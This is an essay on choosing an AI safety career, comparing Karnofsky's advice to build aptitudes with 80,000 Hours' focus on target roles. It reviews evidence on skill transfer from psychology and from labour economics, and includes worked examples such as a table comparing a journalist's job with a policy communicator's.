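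Linch's first example was early cryptocurrency trading. Before about 2019, much of the success went to talented people who saw the opportunity and changed their lives to take it. But Linch added that many of them had already been great traders or programmers, and another reader thought that acting on strange opportunities is a skill people can practise. The example shows that moving quickly can bring success in a new market, often with the help of skills from a neighbouring field. It is less useful as a guide to an AI emergency, because anyone with some money could buy cryptocurrency, while an outsider can't just start running an AI company's safety tests.

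COVID-19 is a closer comparison. Linch mentioned amateur forecasters, Youyang Gu's statistical models, and VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that tracked down vaccine doses in California. Linch thought these efforts were mostly better than similar work by established experts. They relied largely on collecting and analysing information, which outsiders could start at once. But Linch listed important exceptions, including the mRNA vaccines and much of the testing and genetic sequencing, which needed laboratories and people with years of training. So the pandemic supports Linch's view for some kinds of work and Karnofsky's for others.

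The last example was AI safety itself, where Linch had the impression that fairly junior people did much of the most important work. Karnofsky agreed that people could succeed quickly there, as they had in cryptocurrency and the pandemic, because the field was new and neglected. The field has grown a good deal since that exchange in 2021, and newcomers now have to catch up with colleagues who have more experience.

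Karnofsky expected all-rounders to have some opportunities in a crisis, but thought the best ones would go to people who had spent years preparing. He meant senior people at AI companies and in government, people who can run large projects or have large audiences, and people who have worked with large AI models or studied the risks for years. He offered no past cases to support this prediction. It seems most likely to be right about decisions made inside companies and governments, because people can't quickly become trusted senior officials. Linch is more likely to be right about work that anyone can start without permission.

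Linch suggested that people sometimes work as if there were already an emergency, for practice. Karnofsky didn't think people need to practice dropping everything, but thought they need to avoid becoming too attached to their current job and community.

### The reply from 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky's later advice

Staff at 80,000 Hours also replied to the post. They agreed with the vast majority of Karnofsky's advice on which talents to develop, and were unsure whether the remaining differences were disagreements or matters of emphasis. They thought he probably gave more weight to personal fit than they did. They admitted that the five broad categories in their own advice were too general and were often overshadowed by their list of priority career paths. Their new planning process already encouraged people to think about a broad role, which could be as general as "communicator" or as narrow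 as "journalist".

But 80,000 Hours had a practical reason to keep recommending particular jobs. Wiblin said in the interview that most of its users wanted the most concrete advice possible, and that advice about aptitudes would leave them with more of the work to do themselves.

Karnofsky later worked backwards too, from a problem to the jobs that could help with it. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, begins with the main risks from AI and four ways to reduce them: research on making AI systems do what people intend, safety standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and strong security. It then lists the jobs that could contribute and the skills each one requires.

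People who built their skills elsewhere can still do much of the work on the list. Karnofsky thinks safety research takes a lot of technical talent but not necessarily a background in AI, and he has seen people switch from physics and succeed very quickly. Security specialists can learn from a large profession that mostly works on problems outside AI. Generalists can work in government, though they will probably need a long time to have much impact, or take non-technical jobs at AI companies. Some people think those company jobs could do more harm than good by speeding up dangerous technology. Karnofsky considers that view reasonable, and he discloses his wife's role at Anthropic.

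He also kept the central advice of his 2021 post. He thinks people shouldn't rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit, and that it is better, if necessary, to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great one. He advises people to "jog, don't sprint", because he has seen people throw themselves into the cause and damage their mental health and judgement. But he warns that most of these AI jobs require more than following instructions and applying narrow skills. People need their own views on the risks of AI, or an employer whose leaders they trust, so someone waiting outside the field should use some of that time to learn about it.

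The 2021 advice still circulates. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of career advice from past podcast guests, opens with Karnofsky on "just kicking ass at whatever".

Karnofsky was more optimistic by October 2025, when he told Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that whatever people are good at, there is probably a way to use it to help the arrival of advanced AI go better. He said that people who worked on AI safety in earlier years mostly theorised or tried to persuade others to care, and got little feedback, but that there are now many concrete projects with clear goals.

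If he is right, people who start from their strengths have a better chance of finding a use for them. But he originally recommended aptitudes partly because jobs in the field were scarce and it was hard to tell whether you were on track in them, while aptitudes could be tested elsewhere. That reason is weaker if the field now has many well-defined projects, because people can test themselves on the work they eventually want to do. Having many projects doesn't guarantee many paid jobs, though, and some applicants will still have to build their skills elsewhere.

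### When each starting point is stronger

Starting from strengths makes the most sense for people who don't yet know what they are good at, or who have no good offer in the field. It works best when they can find a job where capable colleagues will notice how well they are doing, and when the skill they build there has several possible uses in AI safety.

A target role is a better starting point for people who could get the job now, or after a few months of study. It is also better for careers with fixed entry requirements, such as academia, where Karnofsky said his framework has nothing to add. Choosing a role first can also help people with several equally strong aptitudes, since their strengths don't favor one path, and people who expect to be good at several things but outstanding at none.

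The best starting point can change over a career. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that once someone is very good at what they do, happy to keep doing it and no longer improving much, he changes his advice and tells them to find a way to work on AI. The project manager at the hospital software firm may be close to that point after five years. If she is still learning a lot and no safety organisation will interview her, she has good reason to stay for now, though how long she can wait depends on AI timelines. If she is about to run much the same software release for the sixth time, she should pick a role in AI safety and find out what she lacks for it.

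## How far practice in one task improves another

If the project manager stays at the hospital software firm for two more years, she will probably get better at running software projects. Whether she also gets better at running a research team depends on how far her skills transfer. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, though mostly with tasks far simpler than a job.

### Identical elements

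Around 1900, many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a version of this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they had clearly improved, then estimated the areas of figures of other shapes and sizes. The improvement carried over only partly and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements, such as facts, habits or procedures.

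Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to list the ways two tasks can be alike or different in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002). Three concern content: whether people learned a set procedure or a general principle, whether the new task calls for more speed, more accuracy or a better approach, and how much people have to remember without prompting. Six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people do it alone or with others, and the form it takes, such as speech or writing.

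By this list, the project manager's change of job is smaller than it appears from the job titles. The field of knowledge is very different, but she would still be doing paid work to a deadline, with a team, in an office, through meetings and written plans.

The dimensions have no units, so they can't be added up into a single distance between two tasks. Rennie and Astle (2025), in *Up, down, and all around?*, note that psychologists still have no accepted way to measure that distance, so they used tasks that were almost identical. People saw an array of coloured arrows, then a single arrow that had changed, and judged how its colour, its direction, or both had changed. After 12 training sessions, people who had practised only one of these judgements were no better at the other, and there was some evidence that they got worse at it. People who had practised judging both together improved at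 each one separately.

### What an active control does

Most of the recent evidence on far transfer comes from trials of cognitive training, which includes computer memory games, video games, chess and music lessons. Typically, one group practises for some weeks, and researchers compare its change in test scores with that of a control group.

If the control group does nothing between the tests, the comparison can be misleading. Trained people may try harder on the second test because they expect to do better, or because they have got used to concentrating in front of a screen. In a trial with an active control, the control group also does something demanding that it believes will help, but that lacks the element researchers think causes the improvement. If the training is a memory game, the control group might play a game of searching for shapes that gets harder as the player improves.

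*Interventions for subjective cognitive decline* (2018) pooled trials in people who felt their memory was getting worse. Training appeared to raise test scores by 0.18 standard deviations in the trials without active controls, but by only 0.02 in the three that had them. Weak active controls can also mislead. A laboratory in Padua repeatedly found medium to large benefits from a memory exercise for older adults, but its control groups often only filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same exercise with a demanding search task, they found a small near transfer and no far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give this as one reason results differ between laboratories.

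### Far transfer in 21,968 people

Gobet and Sala also describe the largest summary of these trials, a second-order meta-analysis they carried out with colleagues. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones, and a second-order meta-analysis combines meta-analyses. Theirs covered 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants, from children to older adults.

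People who trained on one memory task got better at other memory tasks (near transfer), even compared with active controls. But average far transfer, for example from memory games to reasoning tests, was only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. When the researchers kept only trials with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily, the average fell to 0.00. The corrected averages for the different kinds of training ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. Chess had the least evidence, with only three samples that had active controls.

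Gobet and Sala reject the idea that an average of zero hides some programmes that work and others that do harm. In the training trials, chance was enough to account for all the variation between types of training, so there was no sign that some types produce far transfer and others don't. To show how much results can vary by chance, they borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, which presents 30 simulated studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employer. A computer drew all 30 from a single population with a correlation of 0.33, using about 40 people per study. The correlations still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56 and, by chance, seemed stronger in large organisations than in small ones.

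Later studies mostly agree. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), Sutton, Catling and colleagues randomly assigned 103 healthy people aged 60 to 84 to either a commercial brain-training app or card and board games on a phone or tablet. They asked both groups to play for at least 15 minutes a day for three months. The brain-training group got better at every game they trained on, but did no better than the other group on any separate test, including a memory test that closely resembled some of the training games.

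*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) pooled eight trials in 722 people with mild cognitive impairment. Far transfer straight after training was 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.35 to 0.81. The estimate fell to 0.00 without one unusual trial. Near transfer was 0.14 and just as uncertain. The trials were small and of poor quality, so they are weak evidence either way.

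Sports teams buy similar products, such as glasses that flicker between clear and dark so that athletes have to pick up visual information faster. Fransen (2024) reports in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* that training with them seems to improve performance on laboratory tests of vision and timing, but studies of ice hockey, badminton and football have not consistently shown better play.

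### The reply from training researchers

Researchers who develop cognitive training have responded to these findings. In 2019, Shawn Green and 47 others argued that because programmes differ, it makes little sense to ask whether "brain training" works. Pergher, Shalchy and colleagues similarly call for studies that systematically compare features of training using the same outcome tests. Gobet and Sala reply that differences between programmes should make results vary by more than chance, and they found no such variation.

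Another reply is that the type of control group hardly matters. In 2020, Jacky Au and colleagues compared trials with active and passive controls and found almost no difference. *Eye-Tracking Training Improves Inhibitory Control in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports the gaps as 0.03 and 0.058 standard deviations. If that is right, expectation can't explain much of the improvement. Gobet and Sala object that Au's team counted some trials more than once, through overlapping meta-analyses, and mixed near transfer with far transfer. In Gobet and Sala's own data, too, the choice of control matters little for near transfer, so mixing the two could hide a difference in far transfer. The objection is good, but researchers still disagree about what counts as an active control, as *How the Design of Technology-Mediated Cognitive Training Paradigms Impacts Efficacy* (2026)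 notes.

Some researchers think that training helps only certain people. In *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task*, Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022) tested whether far transfer depends on near transfer. In an N-back task, people watch a sequence and respond when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. According to the researchers' account, *Who benefits from brain training?*, more than 280 people each completed 13 sessions, and gains in reasoning depended on whether they had also improved on a memory task they hadn't practised.

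Gobet and Sala are wary of treating correlated gains across tests as evidence that training in one task improves another. Someone who happens to be alert on the day of the final tests will do better on all of them, whatever the training did. And if training helped some people and harmed nobody, the average effect would be above zero.

The most surprising evidence on the other side comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 and over. They trained in memory, reasoning or speed of processing (finding things quickly on a screen while dividing their attention), or received no training. Some also had booster sessions one and three years later. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reports that, over 20 years, doctors diagnosed dementia in 105 of 264 people who had speed training with boosters (40 per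 cent) and in 239 of 491 controls (49 per cent). EMJ's *20-Year Study* (2026) gives a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95). Memory and reasoning training made no clear difference.

The controls had no substitute activity, which would be a serious weakness if the trial had measured test scores a week later. But participants' expectations in 1999 seem less likely to have prevented a dementia diagnosis in 2015. The memory and reasoning groups also had just as many sessions and did not get the same result. Even so, only one version of the training worked, and delaying dementia is different from making a 30-year-old better at a new job.

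### Where training does carry over

People can use a principle in a new setting, but they often fail to notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and a follow-up in 1983. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten found it without help. Other students first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups and sending them down different roads. About three in ten of these students then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

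So most of the students could use the idea, but many needed to be told when. In the follow-up, students who compared two such stories applied the idea to a new problem more readily. Someone new to a field might get a similar benefit by comparing a stalled research project with two projects that stalled in an old job, or by asking a colleague which of those old problems the new one most resembles.

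People apply a principle to new kinds of problems more easily when they learn it as a general rule. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are a better guide than small ones. A short lesson made people reason better about everyday problems, including kinds that the lesson hadn't covered. In another experiment, interviewers phoned students on a statistics course and pretended to run a poll about sport. They asked, for example, why the best new baseball players tend to do worse in their second year. Students near the end of the course were more likely than those at the start to mention chance.

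The effect fades more on subjects that weren't used in the training. Fong and Nisbett later taught the same rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better on the subject used in their training, though they still reasoned better about the other one than untrained people did.

Longer training can do more if it exercises the kind of reasoning the other task needs. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett (1988) studied graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. The psychology and medical students got better at statistical reasoning about everyday matters, but the chemistry students did not. Chemistry training is hard but rarely involves the messy, uncertain evidence that psychologists and doctors see all the time.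 The theory of identical elements predicts this difference.

School seems to have broader effects. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies compared children who had to stay in school longer because the school-leaving age had changed with slightly older children who did not. Each extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by one to five points, or about 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations.

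A school year, however, lasts many hundreds of hours, while half of all cognitive-training studies gave people no more than 8 hours and 20 minutes of training, according to a 2014 review cited by Sutton and colleagues. Schools also teach reading, arithmetic and how to sit a test, which all help directly with intelligence tests. In a separate study of about a thousand Scots, Ritchie and two colleagues found that the benefits of education fitted better with gains in particular skills than with a rise in general intelligence.

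The evidence closest to the project manager's case comes from leadership courses. *Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza et al., 2017) combined 335 samples and found that leaders' behaviour at work improved by 0.82 standard deviations. That is a large effect, though some of the studies had no control group. The researchers call this transfer, but they mean that people who learned to give feedback on a course then gave better feedback in their own jobs. This shows that people can learn to manage and can use what they learn at work, but not what happens when they change industries.

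### Early breadth among top performers

A different kind of study looks back at what people at the top of their field practised. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets on 34,839 leading athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. It compares the very best with people just below them, such as Olympic medallists with athletes who were among the best only in their own country, or Nobel laureates with winners of national science prizes.

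The very best had practised more widely. World-class athletes had spent an average of nine years in their youth on two other sports as well as their own. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more disciplines than winners of national prizes, and had more interests outside science. Composers of the most successful operas had written many works in other genres. The differences in breadth were 0.39 standard deviations in music, 0.51 in sport and 0.58 in science. The very best had also made slower progress early on.

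These findings are easy to overstate. Early success still helps a lot. Young athletes who compete at international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach the senior ones. Most senior internationals were never junior internationals, but only because far more young athletes miss the junior championships than reach them. Güllich and colleagues also report that among adults below the highest level, a group that includes nearly everyone planning a career, those who practised their own discipline more performed better, while practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference.

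The comparison may also be misleading. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that the negative link between early and adult performance comes from looking only at people who succeeded. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the same argument with simulations and data from chess and athletics.

Selection can create a false trade-off. Suppose people reach the top if, and only if, they have at least two of three advantages: an early start, a good coach and broad practice. Each advantage goes to half of all children, independently of the others. Among those who reach the top, every late starter practised broadly, because late starters needed both of the other advantages. Only two-thirds of the early starters did. A researcher who studied only the winners would think that starting early makes broad practice less likely, although the two are unrelated among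 all children.

Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of scores and the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average. They rejected both because neither would turn a positive link into a negative one, but *Studying the Best Can Mislead* concludes that selection can. The finding about breadth is still interesting, but it isn't good evidence that breadth caused the success.

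Even if it did, transfer is only one possible reason. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied practice may make people better learners, which would be a form of far transfer. But it may also help them find the discipline that suits them best, or protect them from injury, burnout and getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. Finding a good match is close to Karnofsky's reason for trying out aptitudes early, and it would help even if no skill carried over.

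### From brain training to aptitudes

Brain training is a poor model of learning to manage people. Someone who plays a memory game for ten hours finds almost nothing familiar in a reasoning test, whereas a manager who changes employers does much the same work again. The manager still has to hire people, deal with missed deadlines and handle colleagues who aren't speaking to each other. By Thorndike and Woodworth's standard, many of the elements are identical, and psychologists would call much of the benefit of their earlier experience near transfer, even though the two organisations have nothing else in common.

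The hospital software manager has five years of practice at most of a research manager's main tasks, which is a real advantage. She will still need to learn to review papers, and the planning will be harder when nobody knows whether an experiment will work.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea of becoming good at hard things in general. Someone who spends four years on a difficult doctorate in medieval history to train their mind for AI policy will probably gain little from the difficulty itself, but may gain a lot from particular tasks, such as judging unreliable sources or writing a long argument.

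Employers can still be right to be impressed by the doctorate, because people who are good at one demanding subject tend to be good at others, whether or not studying the first made them so. The physicists Karnofsky saw catch up so quickly in AI may have been exceptionally able before they studied physics, and they already knew much of the mathematics. Someone planning a career may have a quicker way to show the same ability, such as doing a good piece of work on the problem itself.

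An aptitude is most useful for planning when it names tasks that recur from one job to the next. "Organisation building" does this if it means recruiting, budgeting and managing people. "Strategic thinking" does so only if the person can say which everyday tasks it would involve in both jobs.

### A journalist and a policy communicator

A newspaper's health reporter might want a think tank job explaining AI research to government officials. Karnofsky's list puts both jobs under communication. An illustrative list of tasks shows how much of their work the two jobs share.

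| Journalist | Policy communicator | Does the task recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the main point of a long report by the evening | Does the same with research papers and draft laws | Yes |
| Questions experts until the answer makes sense | Questions the think tank's researchers | Yes |
| Explains a technical subject to general readers | Explains it to officials who know the law but not the technology | Yes |
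| Writes to a fixed length and deadline | Writes a one-page brief before a hearing | Yes |
| Checks names, figures and quotations | Checks figures and claims | Yes |
| Judges what readers will care about | Judges what an official is able to do this month | Partly |
| Agrees changes with an editor | Gets researchers, a lawyer and the director to agree on the wording | Partly |
| Persuades people to reveal what others want hidden | Keeps officials' confidences | No |
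| Reports what each side wants | Recommends one option and defends it | No |
| Follows events after they become news | Follows a bill from its first draft and knows who can change it | No |

Half of the tasks recur, and two more partly recur. The reporter has spent years practising reading, questioning and writing under pressure, and someone from inside government may be much worse at them.

A count like this gives every task equal weight, though some matter more than others. The reporter might spend most of the week writing briefs and only an hour following bills, but even an excellent brief is useless if it arrives after the committee has voted. The missing tasks also differ in how hard they are to learn. A colleague can explain in an afternoon how a bill becomes law, but learning which official will quietly block it takes much longer.

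Some old habits could even do harm. A good reporter looks for conflict, publishes quickly and treats a private remark as the start of a story. An official who sees such a remark in print will stop taking the think tank's calls. The reporter would have to unlearn these habits, but the table shows only that the old task doesn't recur.

The reporter can improve the list by showing it to someone in the policy job and asking what is missing and which tasks newcomers most often get wrong. Even a good list doesn't indicate what an employer would pay for those skills, so economists look at how people's wages change when they switch jobs.

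## What workers keep when they change jobs

If the think tank hires the health reporter at the salary the newspaper paid, it probably expects the reporter to be about as valuable as they were to the newspaper. If it offers far less, that may be because much of what the reporter learned is of little use there. Labour economists have applied this reasoning to very large numbers of workers. Wages measure skill crudely, but they come from real jobs that people held for years, so they are a useful check on laboratory studies of transfer.

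### Who pays for training

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker concluded that whether firms or workers pay for training depends on who else can use the new skill. Suppose a course raises what a worker produces from £100 a day to £120. If the skill is completely general, other employers will offer the worker about £120 a day. A firm that paid for the course has to match them or lose the worker, so it gets nothing back. Becker therefore expected workers to pay for general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn, as apprentices do.

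If the skill is useless anywhere else, other employers will still offer £100. The firm can pay £110 and keep £10 a day as its return on the course. The worker earns more by staying, and the firm loses money if it lets the worker go. Becker expected the two sides to share the cost as well as the gain, because if one side paid for everything, the other could end the job without losing anything.

Becker's reasoning may help explain why donors pay for so much AI safety training. A researcher who learns the field at one small nonprofit can take nearly all of that knowledge to the next, so neither nonprofit has much financial reason to pay for the training.

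### The same skills in different proportions

Stanford economist Edward Lazear saw something odd in the idea of firm-specific skill. Economists' usual examples are knowing where the toilets are or who to ask to get something done. Lazear found it hard to believe that such knowledge could explain why, in many studies, an extra year with the same employer raises pay almost as much as an extra year of work in general.

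Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, proposed that every skill is general but that firms need skills in different proportions. He described a small Silicon Valley company that made software for reducing tax bills, where managers had to know some tax law, economics and programming. Many employers want people with one of these skills, but few want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who left would probably have to take a job that didn't use one of them.

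In Lazear's model, a worker has an amount A of one skill and B of another, and a firm gives the first skill a weight w between 0 and 1. The worker's output there is

wA + (1 − w)B

Let A be skill at managing people and B be knowledge of machine learning. A manager with A = 8 and B = 2 joins a software firm that puts a weight of w = 0.8 on A and the rest on B, so she produces 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. She then moves to a research nonprofit where w = 0.4. Her output falls by 35 per cent, to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, although her skills have not changed. A colleague with A = 5 and B = 5 produces 5 at both places.

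The colleague's skills are perfectly portable, but the manager still produces more wherever w is above 0.5. She produces less only if she ends up with an employer that values machine learning more than management.

In Lazear's model, workers choose what to learn before they know whether they will stay with their employer, so how much they should specialise in the skills it uses depends on how likely they are to stay. If p is the probability of staying, they should train as if the weight on the first skill were p times their own firm's weight plus (1 − p) times the average weight elsewhere. If the firm's weight is 0.8 and the average elsewhere is 0.5, someone with a 90 per cent chance of staying should train for a weight of 0.77, and someone with a 30 per cent chance should train for 0.59.

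People choosing between a career path and an aptitude can reason in much the same way, with the target role in place of the current firm. The more confident they are of getting that role, the more closely their training should match its particular mix of skills.

### Thick and thin markets

Workers also tend to keep more of their output when they can expect more job offers. Suppose half of all employers have a weight of 0.8 and half have 0.4. If the manager gets one offer, picked at random, her output in the new job will average 5.6. If she gets two and takes the better one, it will average 6.2, because she ends up at the kind of firm that suits her less only if both offers come from such firms. With many offers, she is almost certain to produce 6.8. Economists call a market with many suitable offers thick and one with few thin. Lazear showed that workers in thick markets specialise more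 and still lose less when they move.

AI safety is a thin market for most jobs. Lazear also expected workers to lose more when they leave jobs in new industries that use unusual combinations of skills. A nonprofit that needs someone to manage scientists, follow interpretability papers and write to donors fits that description. Someone who trains for this mix could find it hard to use all of it elsewhere, and outsiders will rarely have these skills in the right proportions.

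The model also helps explain why firms often pay for training that looks general. Lazear's 2009 journal version gives the example of a firm that may be the only one wanting workers trained in all three of programming, economics and accounting. Its workers won't pay the full cost of learning all three, because other employers wouldn't pay for the combination, so the firm pays part of it.

Lazear tested whether his model could produce effects as large as those in the wage studies. He simulated workers with a 90 per cent chance of staying and drew the firms' weights at random. When the weights could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, time with one employer mattered 0.3 times as much as general experience. When every firm used only one of the two skills, the ratio rose to 0.9. The model can therefore match the largest estimates only if firms differ about as much as possible, and real firms in the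 same line of work are surely more alike than that.

### Industry or occupation

If jobs in the same line of work use skills in similar proportions, people should lose less when they change employers but stay in that line of work. Economists have mostly looked for this effect among displaced workers, who lost their jobs because their employer closed or cut staff.

Derek Neal (1995) found in American surveys of displaced workers that changing industry was more costly for people who had more work experience or had spent longer in the job they lost. He concluded that part of their pay had been for skills that were useful throughout their industry but not outside it. Daniel Parent reached a similar conclusion in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, using two American surveys that follow the same people over time. An earlier study had estimated that ten years with one employer raised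 pay by about 25 per cent. That effect almost disappeared when Parent accounted for people's total time in their industry, though the result varied between occupations.

Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that, other things being equal, five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12 to 20 per cent higher. Once they accounted for time in the occupation, time in an industry or with an employer made relatively little difference. According to the paper's 2004 version, the data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey in which people's past occupations had been recoded.

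These results conflict less than they seem. Someone who leaves an industry often changes occupation too, so a study that tracks only industry changes partly measures the effect of changing occupation. *Industry- and occupation-specific human capital* examined both kinds of change after firms closed. It found that skills were more specific to occupations than to industries, and that people who changed both lost more than people who changed only one.

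This is fairly encouraging for the hospital software manager. If she becomes a research manager, she changes industry completely but stays in much the same occupation. She shouldn't rely on it too heavily, though, because some evidence suggests that managers' skills depend more on their industry than craft workers' skills do.

### Measuring the distance between jobs

Industries and occupations are still rough categories. A carpenter who becomes a cabinetmaker and one who becomes a baker have both changed occupation, but the cabinetmaker can keep using much more of their carpentry skills. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) measured this difference by comparing the tasks people do in each occupation.

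A German survey of about 30,000 employees, run four times between 1979 and 1999, asked whether people did each of 19 tasks, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning. Researchers used the answers to calculate the share of workers in each of 64 occupations who did each task. Nearly 88 per cent of bakers made or installed things, for example, and 34 per cent taught or trained others. The researchers then compared these shares for every pair of occupations.

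The comparison treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. The similarity is calculated by multiplying the two numbers for each task, adding up the results, and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Jobs with the same mix of tasks score 1, and jobs with no tasks in common score 0. The distance between two jobs is 1 minus their similarity.

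In an invented example, a project manager spends six of every ten hours coordinating people, three writing and one on technical work, a mix of (6, 3, 1). A research manager's mix is (5, 2, 3), and a machine learning researcher's is (1, 2, 7).

- **Project manager and research manager:** the products add up to 30 + 6 + 3 = 39. The lengths are √46 and √38, which multiply to about 41.8. The similarity is 39 ÷ 41.8 = 0.93, so the distance is 0.07.
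- **Project manager and researcher:** the products add up to 6 + 6 + 7 = 19. The lengths are √46 and √54, which multiply to about 49.8. The similarity is 19 ÷ 49.8 = 0.38, so the distance is 0.62.

In the German data, the average distance between occupations was 0.24. Printers and paper-makers were the closest pair, at 0.002, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were the furthest apart.

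### What happened to the German workers

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records for more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. The records gave exact dates and wages for each job. The sample included only men who started work in 1975 or later and never worked in East Germany.

When these men changed occupation, they moved to much more similar work than they would have if they had been spread across occupations in proportion to each occupation's size. University graduates also made closer moves as they gained experience. After ten years at work, the typical distance between their old and new occupations had fallen by 0.16.

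Their wages followed the same pattern. Pay in the old job predicted pay in the new one fairly well for graduates who moved to the most similar occupations, but hardly at all for those who moved to the least similar. Some of these men may have moved to similar jobs because they liked the tasks, but as Gathmann and Schönberg point out, that wouldn't explain why past wages predicted new wages less well when the jobs were less alike.

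Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) also calculated what a graduate would lose if he were forced out after ten years in an occupation. He would lose 12.3 per cent of his wage if his next job were closer to the old one than in 90 per cent of moves, and 30.1 per cent if it were further away than in 90 per cent of moves. Both figures leave out the loss of a job that happened to suit him, so the true losses could be larger. In their published abstract, they attribute up to 52 per cent of wage growth to task-specific skill.

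Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* scored jobs on four basic skills and looked at displaced American workers between 1984 and 2000. Here too, wage losses were more closely linked to a change in the mix of skills used than to a change of industry or occupation. Most of the costly moves were to jobs that used much less skill.

That last result points to a weakness in the distance measure. It compares only the proportions of tasks, so the distance between a manager of three people and a manager of three hundred can be zero. People can use it to shortlist jobs where their experience is likely to count, but not to judge whether they are good enough to do those jobs.

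### Skills that build on other skills

The distance is also the same in both directions, so in the invented example the project manager is as far from research as the researcher is from project management. In practice, the researcher could probably learn to run a timetable long before the project manager could learn to design a good experiment.

In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Moh Hosseinioun and colleagues used American survey data on the skills that occupations require to infer which skills depend on others. For example, if nearly every occupation that requires programming also requires mathematics, but many that require mathematics don't require programming, the researchers would infer that programming depends on mathematics. Across many skills, they found a nested structure in which specialised skills tend to build on broad ones.

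They then examined 70 million job changes and found that careers tended to follow the same order. Specialised skills that built on general ones brought higher wages and took longer to learn. This nested structure had also become more pronounced over the previous two decades, which the researchers think has made it harder for people without those general skills to move up.

This suggests that broad and specialised skills are often steps in the same career. Someone who wants to do technical safety research needs mathematics and programming first, and both would still be useful if they never got a research job. But a general skill isn't necessarily a good foundation for every specialism. Lists of job requirements show which skills go together, but they are weaker evidence of the order in which people learned them. People who learn easily may also acquire both kinds of skill and earn more for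 reasons other than those skills.

In *The Hedgehog's Curse*, Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro (2022) measured how concentrated the knowledge used in each occupation was. In both American and Norwegian data, workers who were displaced from their jobs lost more of their earnings if their knowledge was more specialised. Specialising may still be worthwhile, because a specialist may have earned enough extra beforehand to make up for this risk, but specialists have more reason to check that their field will last.

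### Star analysts who changed banks

Moving to an almost identical job can change how well someone performs, because they may have relied partly on their old employer. Wall Street analysts, who study companies and recommend shares, are a good test of this because their job would be nearly the same at a rival bank.

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star from elsewhere, the star's performance dropped sharply, the star's new group worked less well, and the bank's market value fell.

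A later paper from the same research, *Can They Take It With Them?*, looked at which stars' performance declined most. On average, the decline began immediately and lasted at least five years. It was worst for stars who moved alone or went to banks with weaker resources. Those who moved to an equally strong bank did worse for only two years. Stars who brought colleagues with them or moved to a stronger bank showed no significant decline.

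CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of the research for managers, gives more dramatic figures. It describes a permanent fall in performance of up to 20 per cent and attributes only 30 per cent of a star's performance to the star's own abilities. These figures are too simple to plan a career around. If the employer provided 70 per cent of every star's performance, it would be hard to explain how so many stars change employers without any lasting decline.

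Chance may also explain part of the fall. Rival banks are most likely to notice analysts after an unusually good year, which is often followed by a more ordinary one. But that would affect analysts whether they moved alone or with colleagues, so it can't easily explain the difference between the two groups.

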